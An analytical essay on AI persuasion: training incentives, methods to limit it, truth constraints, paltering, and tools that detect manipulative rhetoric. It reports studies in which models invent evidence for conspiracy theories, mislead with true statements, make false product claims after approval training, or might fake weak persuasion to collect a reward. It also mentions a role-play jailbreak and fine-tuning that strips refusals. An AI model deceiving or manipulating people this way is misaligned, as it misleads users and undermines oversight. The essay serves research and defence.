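### Why persuasion is cheap to train

Limiting persuasion means working against a strong tendency in how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards high-scoring outputs, needs many scores, and ordinary people can score outputs for persuasiveness.

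Barnes estimates what this might cost. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 5 million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations that each end with the person reporting their opinion. The sum is large for a research project but small for the industries that might want the result. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, 4,000 times as much.

Scoring explanations for correctness costs much more. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs an hour to check one explanation properly, the same $100 million would buy a million scores instead of 30 million. In some subjects, the specialists would also disagree with each other.

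Developers who have no interest in persuasion can still train their models to be persuasive. Suppose a company asks raters to choose the better of two explanations of a tax rule. Raters who do not know the rule will tend to choose the explanation that sounds more convincing, so the company will end up rewarding convincing explanations when it wanted correct ones. This problem will get worse as models answer questions that fewer raters understand.

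Barnes concedes that opinions reported right after a conversation are an unreliable score, and that follow-up surveys cost more and take longer. But if developers do nothing about persuasion, their systems will probably become more persuasive, so supporters of limits can fairly argue that inaction is not neutral.

### Ways to make a model less persuasive

#### Not rewarding models for convincing people

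The mildest method is for developers to stop rewarding models for changing people's minds. Most of the relevant experiments have instead measured how much persuasiveness a developer can add.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) is based on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how far a speaker can influence a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a listener thinks a policy has a 30% chance of working and will support it if that rises to at least 50%. An adviser who knows the truth publishes a favourable report whenever the policy works, and also in three out of seven cases where it does not. Favourable reports then appear 60% of the time, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of them are about policies that work, so a favourable report raises the listener's estimate to exactly 50%. She therefore supports the policy 60%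 of the time, even though she is rational and knows the adviser's rule. She would support it only 30% of the time under full disclosure, and never if the adviser revealed nothing.

Cheng and You had one language model argue for a claim and another, the listener, give its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 2,700 cases from existing collections of human debates and arguments, and rewarded it when the listener moved towards the claim. The table shows the average movement after three rounds, with the same listener throughout.

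| Persuader | Average gain on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B after training | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 |

The training nearly doubled the small model's effect. It also helped with listeners the model had not trained with. The average gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with one of them, but only from 0.80 to about 0.87 with another. Even before training, the small model moved the first of these listeners further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener in the table, so the scores depend at least as much on the listener as on the persuader. Cheng and You had 45 people check whether the listener's changes of mind looked reasonable, but they did not test whether the models could persuade humans.

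If these results carry over to people, Barnes's budget of $100 million is far too high, because a second program can act as the listener and nobody has to be paid to talk. Anyone with a downloadable model could then add persuasive ability that its developer had avoided training, which would make a voluntary limit easy to undo.

The same table shows that a limit on training would leave most of the ability in place. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were not trained in this experiment, yet both beat the small model that was. However, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small model as persuasive to human listeners as a version of GPT-4o, so restricting the largest models may give less protection than the table suggests.

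A better argument against training models to persuade, even in good causes, is that they may start persuading people of harmful things too. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about a thousand arguments on harmless topics, after removing all the deceptive ones. They then had it talk to simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade them. After the training, the model tried to talk users into conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23% before. The rate rose from 25% to 33% for claims that would weaken human control over AI, and from 0 to 4% for plainly harmful claims. When one user said that kidnapping and torturing people was wrong, the original model agreed but the retrained one disagreed.

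The researchers tested one small model and counted its attempts at persuasion without measuring whether they would work. Still, a company that trains an assistant to sell shoes might not expect the training to make it more willing to promote conspiracy theories.

#### Leaving human weaknesses out of the training data

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany (2025), a law professor, proposes a limit at an earlier stage, when training data is selected. He wants legislators to ban the use of research in behavioural economics and neuroscience in training data. The ban would cover work on framing (how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose), loss aversion, herd behaviour, and how time pressure and rewards influence decisions. He calls such exclusions "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit what a model may say.

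Skladany argues mainly that developers cannot anticipate every way of getting around a guardrail. He cites a hacker who got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game set in a world where the chatbot's rules did not apply. He thinks it is easier to review a collection of text once, before training, than to monitor what a model says to millions of people afterwards. Under his proposal, companies would have to document what they had excluded and open a random sample of their data to inspection. Governments could try to get finished models to reveal excluded knowledge, and could pay outside hackers to do the same. He would allow exceptions for some medical, public health and educational systems.

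The essay reports no test of the idea on a model, and there is reason to doubt it would do much to limit political persuasion. The facts that make models good at changing opinions come from news, statistics and policy reports, which the ban would not cover. Cheng and You likewise found that their models relied mainly on evidence, credibility and descriptions of a proposal's impact. The ban looks more promising for limiting AI's ability to persuade people to act, for example by signing petitions, where facts were not the strongest method. But a model can learn to use emotional appeals and small, escalating commitments from novels, sales letters and ordinary family arguments. Skladany accepts that AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other, but does not consider this a reason to give it the research as well.

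Inspecting the training data would also be difficult. If one document in a million described the forbidden research, an inspector who read a random sample of 10,000 documents would find none that did about 99% of the time. A model that had never read about loss aversion or false urgency might also be worse at recognising them, and therefore less useful for detecting manipulation.

#### Removing or suppressing the ability after training

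Developers could instead train a model as usual and then try to make it less persuasive. One technique, called steering, uses the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Researchers record these numbers when the model is trying to persuade and when it is not, and use the differences to find a direction that represents persuasion. Subtracting that direction from these numbers while the model is running should make it try less hard to persuade, and adding it should have the opposite effect.

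Chang and colleagues built such a direction from 36 pairs of examples. They also built directions for evil, flattery and making things up, three traits that might lead a model to persuade. None of the directions reliably increased the model's unprompted attempts to persuade, whether the researchers applied them to one layer or to all of them. For several kinds of claim, the attempts became slightly rarer. The researchers were testing whether persuasion could emerge by accident, so their experiment does not show that subtracting the persuasion direction would fail, but the small effect of adding it is discouraging.

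Unlearning is a more drastic approach, in which the developer continues training the model until it loses a particular body of knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers have tried this with hazardous science, though apparently not yet with persuasion. The knowledge can sometimes be recovered. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), steering was highly effective at recovering biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a model that had supposedly unlearned it, but could not properly recover another model's unlearned knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

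Persuasion would probably be harder to remove than either of these. A developer can list the facts that a model should no longer know about a virus and test whether they are gone. Linch describes persuasion as a loose family of abilities that includes building relationships, holding attention and shaping preferences, and thinks we understand how good AI is at it much less well than we do for mathematics or cybersecurity. That would make it hard to confirm that persuasion had been removed, or to tell when a model had crossed a company's capability threshold. Much of persuasion is also knowing relevant facts and explaining them clearly, which nobody wants a model to unlearn.

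#### Refusing to persuade

Refusal leaves a model's persuasive ability intact but reduces how often the model uses it. Developers already train models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, so this method needs no new technique. Its record on persuasion is mixed. A benchmark that Chang and colleagues later adapted found that both downloadable and commercial models frequently tried to persuade users of harmful claims when prompted to. However, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for conspiracy theories, while other leading models complied.

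Conspiracy theories are among the easier cases, because a model can often detect one from the request alone. But the instruction in the budget example, to mention a mainstream policy favourably when it came up, looks much like ordinary advertising. A model that refused every such request would also turn down charities, public health agencies and people who want help with a cover letter.

Users can also train a downloadable model to stop refusing. Chang and colleagues trained the same small model on harmful responses, which raised the rate at which it tried to promote plainly harmful claims from 0 to 82%. They ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and the longest took four hours, so someone who wanted to remove a model's refusals would need about as much equipment.

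#### Shorter and slower replies

Limiting the AI's replies to the length and speed of the debaters' was a much simpler change, and it produced the clearest reduction in persuasiveness with human listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, from nearly 14 to just under 10, even though people stayed in the conversation for just as many turns.

Cutting the length by five-sixths therefore removed only about 30% of the effect. The restricted AI could still talk to millions of people at once, which no debater can. An operator who wanted to persuade people would have no reason to adopt the limit voluntarily, and the limit would deny long answers to everyone who wanted them. If the law required it for political chatbots, though, compliance would at least be easy to check.

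### Rewarding correctness without persuasiveness

A proposal posted on an internet forum in 2026 tries to keep what is useful about AI arguments by aiming for an AI that is unusually good at being correct and unusually bad at convincing people of anything incorrect. The concern is that an AI far more capable than humans could mean well but be mistaken about ethics, and if it were persuasive enough, it could talk humanity into a permanent error. The author would prefer a pause in frontier AI development and offers the idea in case there isn't one.

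If professional philosophers graded an AI's arguments to improve its philosophy, they would train it to produce arguments that philosophers find persuasive, whether or not the arguments are right. One proposal is to use ordinary human feedback, except that the model loses points when a person approves an answer that is provably wrong.

The notation from the previous section shows what this would change. Suppose a model convinces raters of its correct answers with probability *a* and of its wrong answers with probability *b*, and that a share *q* of its answers are correct. If it gains one point for every approved answer, its average score is *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*. If it loses a point whenever someone approves a wrong one, the score becomes

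*q* × *a* − (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here is how two models would score if half of their answers were correct.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Score for approval alone | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally convincing when right or wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Convincing mainly when right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Approval alone favours the first model, even though listeners learn nothing from its success, while the penalty favours the second. A model can improve its score by being right more often or by becoming less convincing when it is wrong, and both would make its arguments a better guide to the truth. Unlike the other methods, this one would not reduce persuasion in every case.

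The author doubts that it would work, partly because reinforcement learning is probably an inadequate way to make an AI trustworthy in general. The model might only pretend to be bad at persuasion to collect the reward. To avoid convincing people of its wrong answers, it would presumably need some understanding of what convinces people, and the scoring would not force it to lose that knowledge. The author is unsure whether the method would reduce or increase the overall risk, and presents it as a first sketch of something that ought to be possible.

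The greatest difficulty is that the proposal was meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. A developer can penalise approval of a false theorem, because a proof checker can show that it is false. No such check exists for the claim that we owe as much to people in the distant future as to people alive today. The developer could leave such questions out of training and hope that good habits carry over from mathematics. If philosophers graded them instead, the original problem would return, and a model that could tell the two kinds of question apart might learn to be honest about theorems and persuasive about ethics.

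The author had earlier hoped that an AI could do moral philosophy by writing proofs, but concluded that this approach works for only some questions. A proof can show that a moral conclusion follows from certain premises, but someone still has to judge whether to accept the premises.

### Why Barnes preferred detection

Barnes explained why persuasion is so easy to train but did not think limiting it was the most promising response. Barnes expected limits to be hard to achieve because everyone is so excited about building powerful AI. Companies could at least avoid promoting persuasive applications, for instance by forbidding customers to use their models for marketing. Barnes was more enthusiastic about learning to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and about software that identifies manipulative content for its users.

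Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return, after which the people who control very persuasive systems could take over any effort to certify AI as truthful and use it for their own purposes. If most people already relied on trustworthy assistants and filters by then, those tools would protect them. On this view, limits on persuasion would still help even if they only worked for a few years, because they would give people more time to build the filters and learn to trust them.

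## The case for restricting AI to accurate arguments

A less persuasive chatbot would be worse at both spreading and correcting false beliefs. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes work at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon in which chatbots countered emerging conspiracy theories before people had become attached to them. Supporters of restricting AI to accurate arguments want to keep uses like this, and object only to arguments that are false or misleading.

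Restricting AI to accurate arguments would be unnecessary if people could tell good advice from bad by themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a record of arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. When they weren't told the answers, they followed the reliable chatbot 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

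The researchers had deliberately chosen confusing questions. Students in a trial run got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. People may do better on subjects they know, and truthful arguments had an advantage when participants were already very confident in their answer. But people often ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, and they seldom find out within minutes whether the advice was right. If listeners cannot filter out falsehoods, someone else has to do it before the argument reaches them.

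### Truthful AI as a standard

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that AI should meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people do. The paper warns about systems that choose their statements for their effects. An AI that sells things, for instance, might say whatever is most likely to lead to a sale, and it could tell personalised lies to millions of people without anyone having intended to deceive them. One reason for the higher standard is that courts can punish an employee who lies but not a program. A strict standard might also have fewer drawbacks for AI, since a program's freedom to lie matters less than a person's and developers can monitor programs more closely.

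The proposal depends on a distinction between honesty and truthfulness:

- An AI is honest if it states something only when it believes it.
- An AI is truthful if it states something only when it is true.

Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness over honesty, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the facts without deciding whether a program has beliefs. Honesty also has a loophole, because a system rewarded in training both for being honest and for telling customers that a useless product works can do both by coming to believe that the product works.

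No system can be right every time, so they proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise this. A chatbot that makes up a trial is negligent, but one that repeats a figure from a reputable report is not, even if the report later turns out to be wrong. The standard could become stricter as the technology improves. Some institutions could certify systems before release, and others could rule on complaints afterwards.

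This standard is deliberately narrow. It doesn't depend on why the AI made a statement or how the listener took it, and it almost always allows the AI to stay silent. Evans and colleagues would also like AI to avoid paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, but they left this out of their main standard because they thought it too vague to enforce as a first step.

### Testing a truth constraint

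Costello and colleagues have since tested how much less persuasive an AI is when it has to argue truthfully. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against it, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Most people sent four or five messages, and the typical conversation in the first three studies lasted a little over five minutes.

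| Version of the AI | Participants | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The figures come from the July 2026 revision of the paper, except those for standard GPT-4o, which come from the January version. The revision changed the other estimates by only a few tenths of a point.

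Without a truth constraint, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant initially gave a 49% chance to the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The version without safeguards cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings, and the participant ended at 99%. Being convinced by this AI was therefore no evidence that a claim was true, by the test of truth-independence.

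With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 8% that far, an advantage for truth that the averages do not show. Promotion more often left people thinking that the theory might be partly true.

None of the studies had a control group that discussed something else, so some of each shift may be ordinary drift in people's ratings. If ratings rose by two points on their own, the true effects in the first study would be 11.6 for promotion and 14.1 for debunking. It is therefore less certain that the two effects are equal than that both are large. But a steady drift could not explain why promotion became so much weaker under the truth constraint.

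The fourth study's 1,272 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, which were among the best models available in early 2026. Each model had its developer's usual safeguards. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, while other models complied. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o, so people had more claims to check.

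#### What weakened the false arguments

The constraint was a few lines in the system prompt telling GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for both accuracy and successful persuasion. The January version of the paper has enough detail to estimate roughly how much this reduced the AI's effect.

When the researchers told the constrained model to promote a theory, it actually tried to do so in 85.4% of conversations. They read through the other 60 or so and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, brought in accurate facts about it, and ended up arguing against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Since belief rose by 4.8 points across all the conversations, it must have risen by about 8.1 points in those where the model did as it was told:

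0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8

Without the constraint, the average rise had been 11.9 points. Of the seven-point reduction, a little over half therefore came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from conversations in which the model refused or changed sides. (The January version says that the effect fell by 67% when the model complied, but this does not fit its other figures. About 67% of the effect seems to have remained.)

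The arguments for conspiracy theories became weaker because the model could no longer rely on invented evidence. An automated fact-checker rated standard GPT-4o's claims for these theories at an average of 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and the accuracy constraint raised this to 90. Debunking claims already scored 89, so the constraint had less to remove from them. Debunking also works mainly by giving people facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a debunking AI lowered belief by only 3.8 points when they told it to avoid evidence, but by 11.6 when it supplied facts without being told to persuade.

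However, the researchers changed two things at once. The prompt in the other studies explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence, and the constrained version both removed this permission and required accuracy. Some of the improvement may have come from removing the permission alone. A company promoting a policy will usually not mention truth in its prompt, so its results might fall somewhere between those of the two versions.

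The constrained model was also tested on a separate sample of people, who were about eleven years younger on average than those who talked to standard GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this study separately, and they now label its results exploratory. The comparison within the study is more reliable because they randomly assigned which side each person heard. The constrained model moved people more than twice as far towards the better-supported view as away from it.

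### Correcting people afterwards

An AI's arguments would matter less if any damage they did were easy to undo. Participants who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory all then read a notice that it might have made things up. Next they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the full earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions, and which rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the study without safeguards and by 14.6 points in the study with standard GPT-4o, leaving people less convinced, on average, than at the start.

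This shows that a short conversation with a dishonest AI does not necessarily fix a belief in place. But the conditions for correcting the belief were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes and from a system with exact information about the lies. Participants who had just learned that an AI had deceived them could also guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The woman with the budget would get no such correction, since only the company that wrote the hidden instruction would know she needed one.

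She might not look for a correction either, because people liked the misleading AI. In the first study, participants gave the AI that promoted conspiracy theories 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.1 for the one that debunked them. They also thought it was more collaborative and made stronger arguments, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They considered the two about equally unbiased.

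This may be partly because people had chosen theories they half believed, so the debunking AI contradicted them. An invented fact is also almost certain to be new to the listener. Whatever the cause, a company that judged its chatbot by customer satisfaction could find that the dishonest version scored higher.

### Misleading people with true statements

The constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, even though nearly all its claims were accurate. It did this by paltering, which involved picking out suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting true statements side by side so that they implied something false. For example, a chatbot could accurately report that officials destroyed some files and that a witness later died, and leave the listener to connect the two.

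Paltering also worked without the constraint. Costello and colleagues found that promotion still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three studies. Some of these shifts may have been justified, because an accurate argument can reasonably make someone more confident of a claim that may well be true. People chose the theories themselves, and not all of them are known to be false. One common topic was the possibility that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

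There is also evidence that ordinary training encourages paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that advised shoppers. The shoppers could see only the products' prices, while the models had some or all of the information about their features. Training the models on users' approval increased paltering more than any other misleading habit measured, and nearly doubled its estimated harm to the shoppers' decisions, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. The estimated harm from claims made without evidence was 0.53. In this setting, a rule that removed unsupported claims but allowed paltering would have left the more harmful tactic in place.

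Including a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint in the prompt can have the same effect. It raised the share of Llama 3.3 70B's political answers that paltered from 0 to 19%. This is close to what the company did in the budget example.

Fact-checking does not solve this problem, because it usually splits a text into separate claims and checks each one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking based on formal logic, acknowledges that this can preserve the truth of every claim but lose what the claims implied together. The method works much better for arithmetic. One system in the survey checks claims about companies' finances against their official filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. It could have caught the two false statistics in the budget conversation if the trials had published their data in a suitable form.

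#### Asking further questions

Evans and colleagues expected this difficulty and proposed a remedy called *truthfulness amplification*, in which a user who suspects that a truthful AI has been selective asks it directly. The woman could ask whether she would change her mind after a day of researching basic income, or whether an independent auditor would consider the last few minutes of conversation misleading. If the true answer were yes, the AI could not say no without stating a negligent falsehood, provided that auditors had judged enough similar conversations for the answer to be clear.

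For the trials, she could simply ask how many there had been and how the rest turned out. A truthful chatbot would then have to tell her about the disappointing ones, say that it did not know, or decline to answer. Evans and colleagues hope that people would learn to distrust any system that declined.

The remedy depends on users being suspicious enough to ask questions. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong, so many users would probably never ask a second question. Software could ask the questions for them whenever a chatbot argued for something, and show them the answers. Users would then not need to suspect anything, but the chatbot's operator would have to allow it.

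#### A standard that covers omissions

The other reply is to widen the standard so that an AI must also include whatever would change a reasonable listener's conclusion. A chatbot that cited six trials of a policy would have to mention that researchers had run 20 and describe the overall result. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which examines misleading previews of news stories, suggests that this can often be a small change. Effective corrections mostly restored missing context and did not require extensive rewriting.

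Finding the omission is harder. In *RCMN* (2026), models could often tell how readers were likely to interpret a misleading public message without seeing the wider evidence. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on an omission. A developer has an advantage because it can check what its model looked up before answering. If the chatbot had retrieved all 20 trials and reported only the best six, the developer could see that in its records.

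People also disagree about which answers are misleading. Liang and colleagues asked human raters to label paltering and similar habits. The raters' agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70 to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the raters agreed. A rule against misleading omissions could therefore work for flagrant examples, but a regulator who enforced it in doubtful cases would be imposing one reading among several.

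### Building the constraint into the model

The constraint that Costello and colleagues tested was part of the system prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can leave it out. The company in the budget example had no reason to include it. The researchers offered it as a proof of concept and did not expect it to stop anyone determined to misuse a model.

Even an operator that instructs its AI to be truthful may undo that instruction by rewarding success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although the models were told to remain truthful, misconduct increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other, which was the only improvement. Most of the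 increases were small in absolute terms, and another AI judged the outputs. Still, it is worrying that they appeared after one round of training in which the models were never told to be dishonest.

Developers could train models to use only accurate arguments. This looks feasible, since models often seem able to distinguish true claims from false ones. GPT-4o found accurate material when the prompt required it. Liang and colleagues found that training a model to win approval had the opposite effect. When one of their models had information that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% afterwards. Separate tests suggested that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than becoming much more confused about them.

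*TruthRL* (2025) tries to train models in the opposite direction. It gives a model one point for a correct answer, nothing for admitting that it does not know, and minus one for a false answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If a model gains one point for a true answer, loses one for a false answer and scores zero for admitting ignorance, answering raises its expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who wanted more caution could raise the penalty. If a false answer lost *k* points, the model would do better to answer only when *p*, its probability of being right, was greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A penalty of nine points would teach the model to answer only if it was more than 90% sure.

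A reward like this discourages invention but not paltering, because a chatbot loses no points for omitting 14 disappointing trials. Rewarding accuracy in longer answers can also encourage padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that one training method, which rewards a model according to how many of its claims a checker can support, gives just as much credit for true statements that do not address the question. Since AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from the number of claims it can make, a careless reward for accuracy might even make a model more persuasive.

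Some developers have already changed how their models respond to requests for harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories almost every time someone asked them to. By February 2026, the latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

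These improvements are refusals to argue for particular conclusions, and a model that refuses to promote terrorism may be no more accurate about basic income. They show that a developer can make a large change within months, and that an operator who dislikes one company's limits may only have to switch to another company's model. Anyone who can retrain a downloadable model can remove its refusals, and could remove a truth constraint in much the same way.

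### Deciding what is accurate

Restricting AI to accurate arguments requires someone or something to decide which claims are true. Having people check the 95,707 claims in their first three studies would have been too expensive, so Costello and colleagues used another AI with web access. Earlier research had found that its verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The finding that the constrained model was accurate therefore depends on another AI's assessment.

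This is probably good enough for well-documented conspiracy theories. The method is weaker where both systems have learned the same popular mistake, since the persuader would repeat it and the checker would pass it. If developers trained models on the checker's scores, the models might also learn which errors it tends to miss. Developers could reduce this risk by having people examine a random sample of claims and spend extra time on those that changed listeners' minds the most.

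A more serious danger, which Barnes raised, is that powerful groups could take over the process for their own purposes. Evans and colleagues share this fear of censorship and propaganda, and worry that a fixed official account of the truth could make mistakes harder to discover. They would concentrate on severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would recognise, and think avoiding these would prevent much of the harm. They also want the people who judge accuracy to keep reviewing their earlier decisions.

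For disputed questions, they suggest judging how confidently an AI makes a claim. One of their examples is whether a high minimum wage reduces employment, which informed people disagree about. It would be negligent for an AI to flatly deny that it does, but an AI could argue that the effect seems small in most places if it added that many people interpret the evidence differently. They would even let an AI argue that the Earth is flat, as long as it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees.

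This would protect unpopular ideas that may turn out to be right, but a skilled persuader could exploit it. A chatbot could comply by attaching a brief caveat to a long, one-sided argument, and the listener might remember only the argument. Evans and colleagues concede that hedging may not protect everyone from highly skilled deception, and suggest that an AI that departs from the consensus could also be required to explain it.

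## The case for detecting manipulative language, and how detectors work

A truth constraint protects people only if whoever runs the chatbot adopts it, and the company in the budget example had a strong incentive not to. A detector could run on the woman's own computer, where the company couldn't remove it. It would work on a newspaper column or a politician's speech as well as on a chatbot's reply, because it examines only the text. The chatbot would stay as persuasive as before, so it could still talk people out of conspiracy theories. The woman would see the whole reply with a few phrases underlined, and could ignore the underlining if she disagreed.

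Supporters also see a gap in existing tools, most of which rate a source's reliability or check its claims. As Kang, Noels and De Bie point out in *Vigil* (2026), a credible source can still use manipulative rhetoric, and a biased one can make a sound argument. They built a browser extension that analyses how a text presents its information.

### Building the filters early

*Risks from AI persuasion* defines highly competent persuasion by its effect on someone who has been warned that an AI may lie and can show them fake sources, and who then talks to it for as long as they like. About half the time, the person comes away trusting the AI more than any other source of information, for at least a few days. People in that state would probably ask the AI which filter to install, so Barnes's hurry to get filters adopted makes sense.

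Barnes put the chance of this at only 15% and described the number as very made-up. The estimate counts only cases where it became possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. But the precaution takes fairly little effort. Barnes suggested building simple tools now, designed so that developers can swap in stronger models later.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) has a more detailed plan for such a tool, called rhetoric highlighting. It would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a work they cite. Minor problems would get a faint underline, and colours would distinguish different kinds of manipulation. Readers could hover over a mark for a one-line explanation, click for the evidence, or hide a whole category. Writers could run the same software on their drafts. It would work in five steps:

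1. Split the text into the claims it makes or implies.
2. Fetch the relevant passages from cited works, along with other background.
3. Run classifiers for different kinds of rhetorical problem.
4. Estimate how serious each possible problem is.
5. Choose which ones to show, leaving out unclear or repetitive flags.

Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading this way could take 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars. A newspaper could spread the cost over thousands of readers, but a chatbot's reply has only one reader, so a detector for private conversations would have to be much cheaper.

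Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people publish. In a society where readers expect honesty and someone will take the trouble to expose a lie, "honesty is generally the best policy", but people often benefit from lying where it is considered normal. Forethought thinks that good tools, arriving at the right time, could push a society towards expecting honesty and exposing lies.

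Whether they would do so depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a misleading article gains its writer one unit of influence if no warning appears, and loses them three units of reputation if one does. If a detector marks half of all misleading articles and no honest ones, writers who mislead people lose one unit on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1), so honesty is the better policy. If the detector also marks 40% of honest articles, honest writers lose 1.2 units on average (0.4 × −3 = −1.2), and misleading people becomes the better policy again.

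The argument also assumes that writers have a reputation to lose. Forethought makes the claim mainly about people who publish under their own names, and a fraudster with a disposable account would have little to fear. The company in the budget example would be somewhere in between, because it has a reputation but only the woman would see the warnings unless her software shared them.

### How a detector is built

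Most detectors start from a list of techniques. In 1939, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis published seven in a study of the speeches of Father Coughlin, an American radio priest, so that people could learn to guard against them. By 2019, researchers had listed eighteen that were common in news articles, according to *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025). One is loaded language, the use of words with strong emotional implications to influence an audience.

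The list of manipulative techniques that a detector uses limits what it can find. Many lists, for example, leave out overwhelming someone with statistics, which seems to be how AI beats human debaters.

Next, people read sample passages and label the techniques they find. Their instructions can be very broad. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) defines persuasive text as text that uses language in a specific way to influence readers, which would cover a recipe that urges cooks not to overmix the batter. Labellers therefore need the more specific list of strategies that accompanies the definition. The researchers also had language models rewrite persuasive passages to make the persuasion harder to notice while keeping every technique, which is one way to produce difficult examples.

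Developers can use the labelled passages to train a classifier, a program that learns which word patterns tend to go with which labels. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe one for journalists and fact-checkers in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*. It gives each sentence a confidence score for each of 23 techniques.

The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions and use the labelled passages only to test it. *ExTax* (2026) defines five emotional appeals in its instructions and has the model answer yes or no for each, defaulting to no unless it is fully sure. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) uses a separate request for each technique, so the model considers only one at a time.

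Kang and colleagues offer a language model and a much simpler method that looks for particular words and phrases. The simple method takes less than a thousandth of a second, while a small language model running in the browser typically takes about three and a half seconds. Neither sends the text to another computer, which matters if the text is private, such as a conversation about someone's finances.

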